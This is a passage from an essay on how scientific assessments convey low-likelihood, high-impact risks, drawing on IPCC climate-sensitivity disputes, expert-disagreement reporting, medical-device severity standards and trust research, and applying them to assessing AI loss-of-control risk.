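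A second range takes little work to add, but its position can make it easy to ignore. A planner may still design a sea wall around the main range. The label may also lead people to think the IPCC has judged the outcome improbable, when it may only have been unable to judge how probable the outcome is. Willy Aspinall, who worked on the elicitation, said in a University of Bristol announcement that considering only the likely range, as the 2013 report did, would probably lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks.

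In February 2025, governments approved an outline for the IPCC's next report on physical science that includes a separate chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points, and low-likelihood, high-impact events. Reserving a chapter before the authors argue over numbers makes it hard for them to omit the subject, though they can still leave most of it out of the summary.

### Some of us think 17%, some of us think 5%

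In 2007, the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was "likely" (at least 66%) to eventually warm the planet by 2.0 to 4.5°C. If the remaining third is split evenly between higher and lower values, the chance of more than 4.5°C is about 17%. The IPCC wrote that higher values "cannot be excluded" but did not publish the 17% figure. The physicist Socolow (2011) asked why in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*.

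Martin Manning, one of the working group's leaders, explained that some authors considered warming above 4.5°C very unlikely, while others thought it too hard to put a probability on the upper end. Socolow inferred that the first group would have put the chance at about 5%. Eleven published estimates were similarly divided. Five put the chance at 3 to 9%, one at 14%, four at 22 to 28% and one at 48%.

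Socolow proposed that authors try to persuade one another as usual, then report any remaining disagreement. They would state each group's probability, explain why the groups differ and suggest what research might resolve the difference. The next assessment team could then check which view had held up. The IPCC's procedures already required lead authors to record scientifically valid views they could not reconcile with the consensus, but Socolow found this instruction "relatively well hidden away" in an annex.

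Standard terms can hide such a split. If one author puts the probability of an outcome at 81% and another at 93%, both can sign a sentence that calls it "likely", even though 93% also counts as "very likely" on the IPCC's scale. Socolow wanted the text to report both judgements.

Later research suggests that readers would have benefited from seeing the disagreement in 2007. The IPCC's 2021 report gave climate sensitivity a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. If the probability outside each range is split evenly above and below it, the chance of exceeding 4.5°C is between 5% and 17%. Neither group had been clearly right, but a minister would have learned more from both figures than from "cannot be excluded".

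Reporting each group's view separately would have been easy for the rival views of loss of control in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. But readers who want a single number don't get one, and they may choose whichever group's view is more convenient.

### Rival teams

In their 2007 commentary, Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested replacing some of the IPCC's large assessments with short reports on particular dangers, such as the ice sheets. They thought a full assessment might be needed no more than once a decade. According to the extracts in Grist, smaller groups would write the short reports, "perhaps even" competing teams.

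The two American earthquake studies of the 1980s show the benefit and the cost of using rival teams. A single study could have hidden the problem with how teams handled their experts, but the regulator had to help pay for a third project to find that problem. Rival reports on AI would be most useful if the teams agreed in advance on definitions and dates. Otherwise one team might estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and the other the chance of a million deaths by 2030, and readers couldn't compare the two estimates.

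### Letting severity decide

A technical standard has to tell companies what to do, so recording who disagrees is of limited use. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, takes another approach. The manufacturer identifies hazards and the foreseeable sequences of events that could lead to harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of each harm, compares the result with criteria set beforehand, and reduces any risk that is too high. If it cannot estimate the probability, it must list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk.

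Software is the usual example, because programming errors do not cause failures at a measurable rate, as wear in a valve does. A related standard for medical software, IEC 62304, originally required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail when deciding how strictly to develop it. If a software failure in a drug pump could kill a patient, the strictest requirements applied, however reliable the programmers believed their code to be. ISO and IEC committees agreed on these rules by consensus, and regulators in the United States and Europe recognise both standards.

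In the AI example, such a rule would require any system able to kill 10 million people to pass a shutdown test, however unlikely the catastrophe. That could waste money. Suppose the precaution costs the equivalent of 5,000 lives and the true chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The expected toll is then 100 deaths, so the precaution costs at least 50 times what it would save on average. Drafters can limit this waste by requiring a plausible sequence of events leading to the harm, as ISO 14971 does. A spreadsheet program would then not need a shutdown test merely because someone can imagine it causing a catastrophe. Drafters would still have to agree on which AI systems have the necessary capabilities. Medical device manufacturers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and may weigh a remaining risk against the benefits to patients, so a severe hazard does not automatically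 keep a device off the market.

If even a severity rule cannot pass as a full standard, a committee can publish it as a Technical Specification or a Publicly Available Specification, which need fewer votes. This would give companies a test to try while the committee gathers evidence for a stronger document, but they could ignore a specification more easily than a full standard.

### Does candour cost credibility?

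If an assessment describes many unlikely disasters, many of them will never happen. NASA was criticised for its 1992 ozone warning, and an AI assessment could draw similar criticism after a few years without a disaster. Stating a probability is some defence, since a 5% chance implies that the event will probably not occur, but newspapers may omit the number.

Stating uncertainty usually reduces trust only slightly, and mostly when writers express it in words instead of a numerical range. This is suggested by five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Even authors concerned mainly with their reputation may therefore do better to give a percentage than to write "cannot be excluded".

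Socolow later helped test the question on sea-level forecasts. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) found that Americans trusted scientists more when a forecast included both a best and a worst case. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust. The gain disappeared when people also read that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. This is a problem for writers on loss of control, who would have to make a similar admission.

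Reporting open disagreement among experts may do more harm than reporting a wide range of estimates. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) found that error ranges and similar technical uncertainty generally did no harm, whereas reports of conflict among experts tended to have negative effects. This favours a SSHAC distribution, which the whole panel can endorse, over Socolow's rival camps. However, most of this research tested members of the public reading short passages, and ministers and their advisers, who read assessments as part of their work, may react differently.

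Governments and companies might also find it easier to disown a text that reports dissent. A developer that disliked a safety test could quote the six experts who put the risk at 0.1%. NRC expects its procedure to make regulators more likely to accept a study and quicker to review it, but does not promise acceptance. The Swiss regulator could impose its figures on reluctant operators, but no international body has that power over AI developers, so an AI assessment depends much more on persuading its readers.

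Members of a minority may also exaggerate to raise the group's mean. SSHAC makes this harder by requiring experts to defend their reasoning and to estimate what the rest of the field believes, and its integrators can give less weight to an expert who cannot do so. Test questions offer less protection, because an expert can answer those honestly and exaggerate only on the question that matters. Under Socolow's method, an expert who exaggerated would change only their own entry in the text, where readers could compare it with the reasons given.
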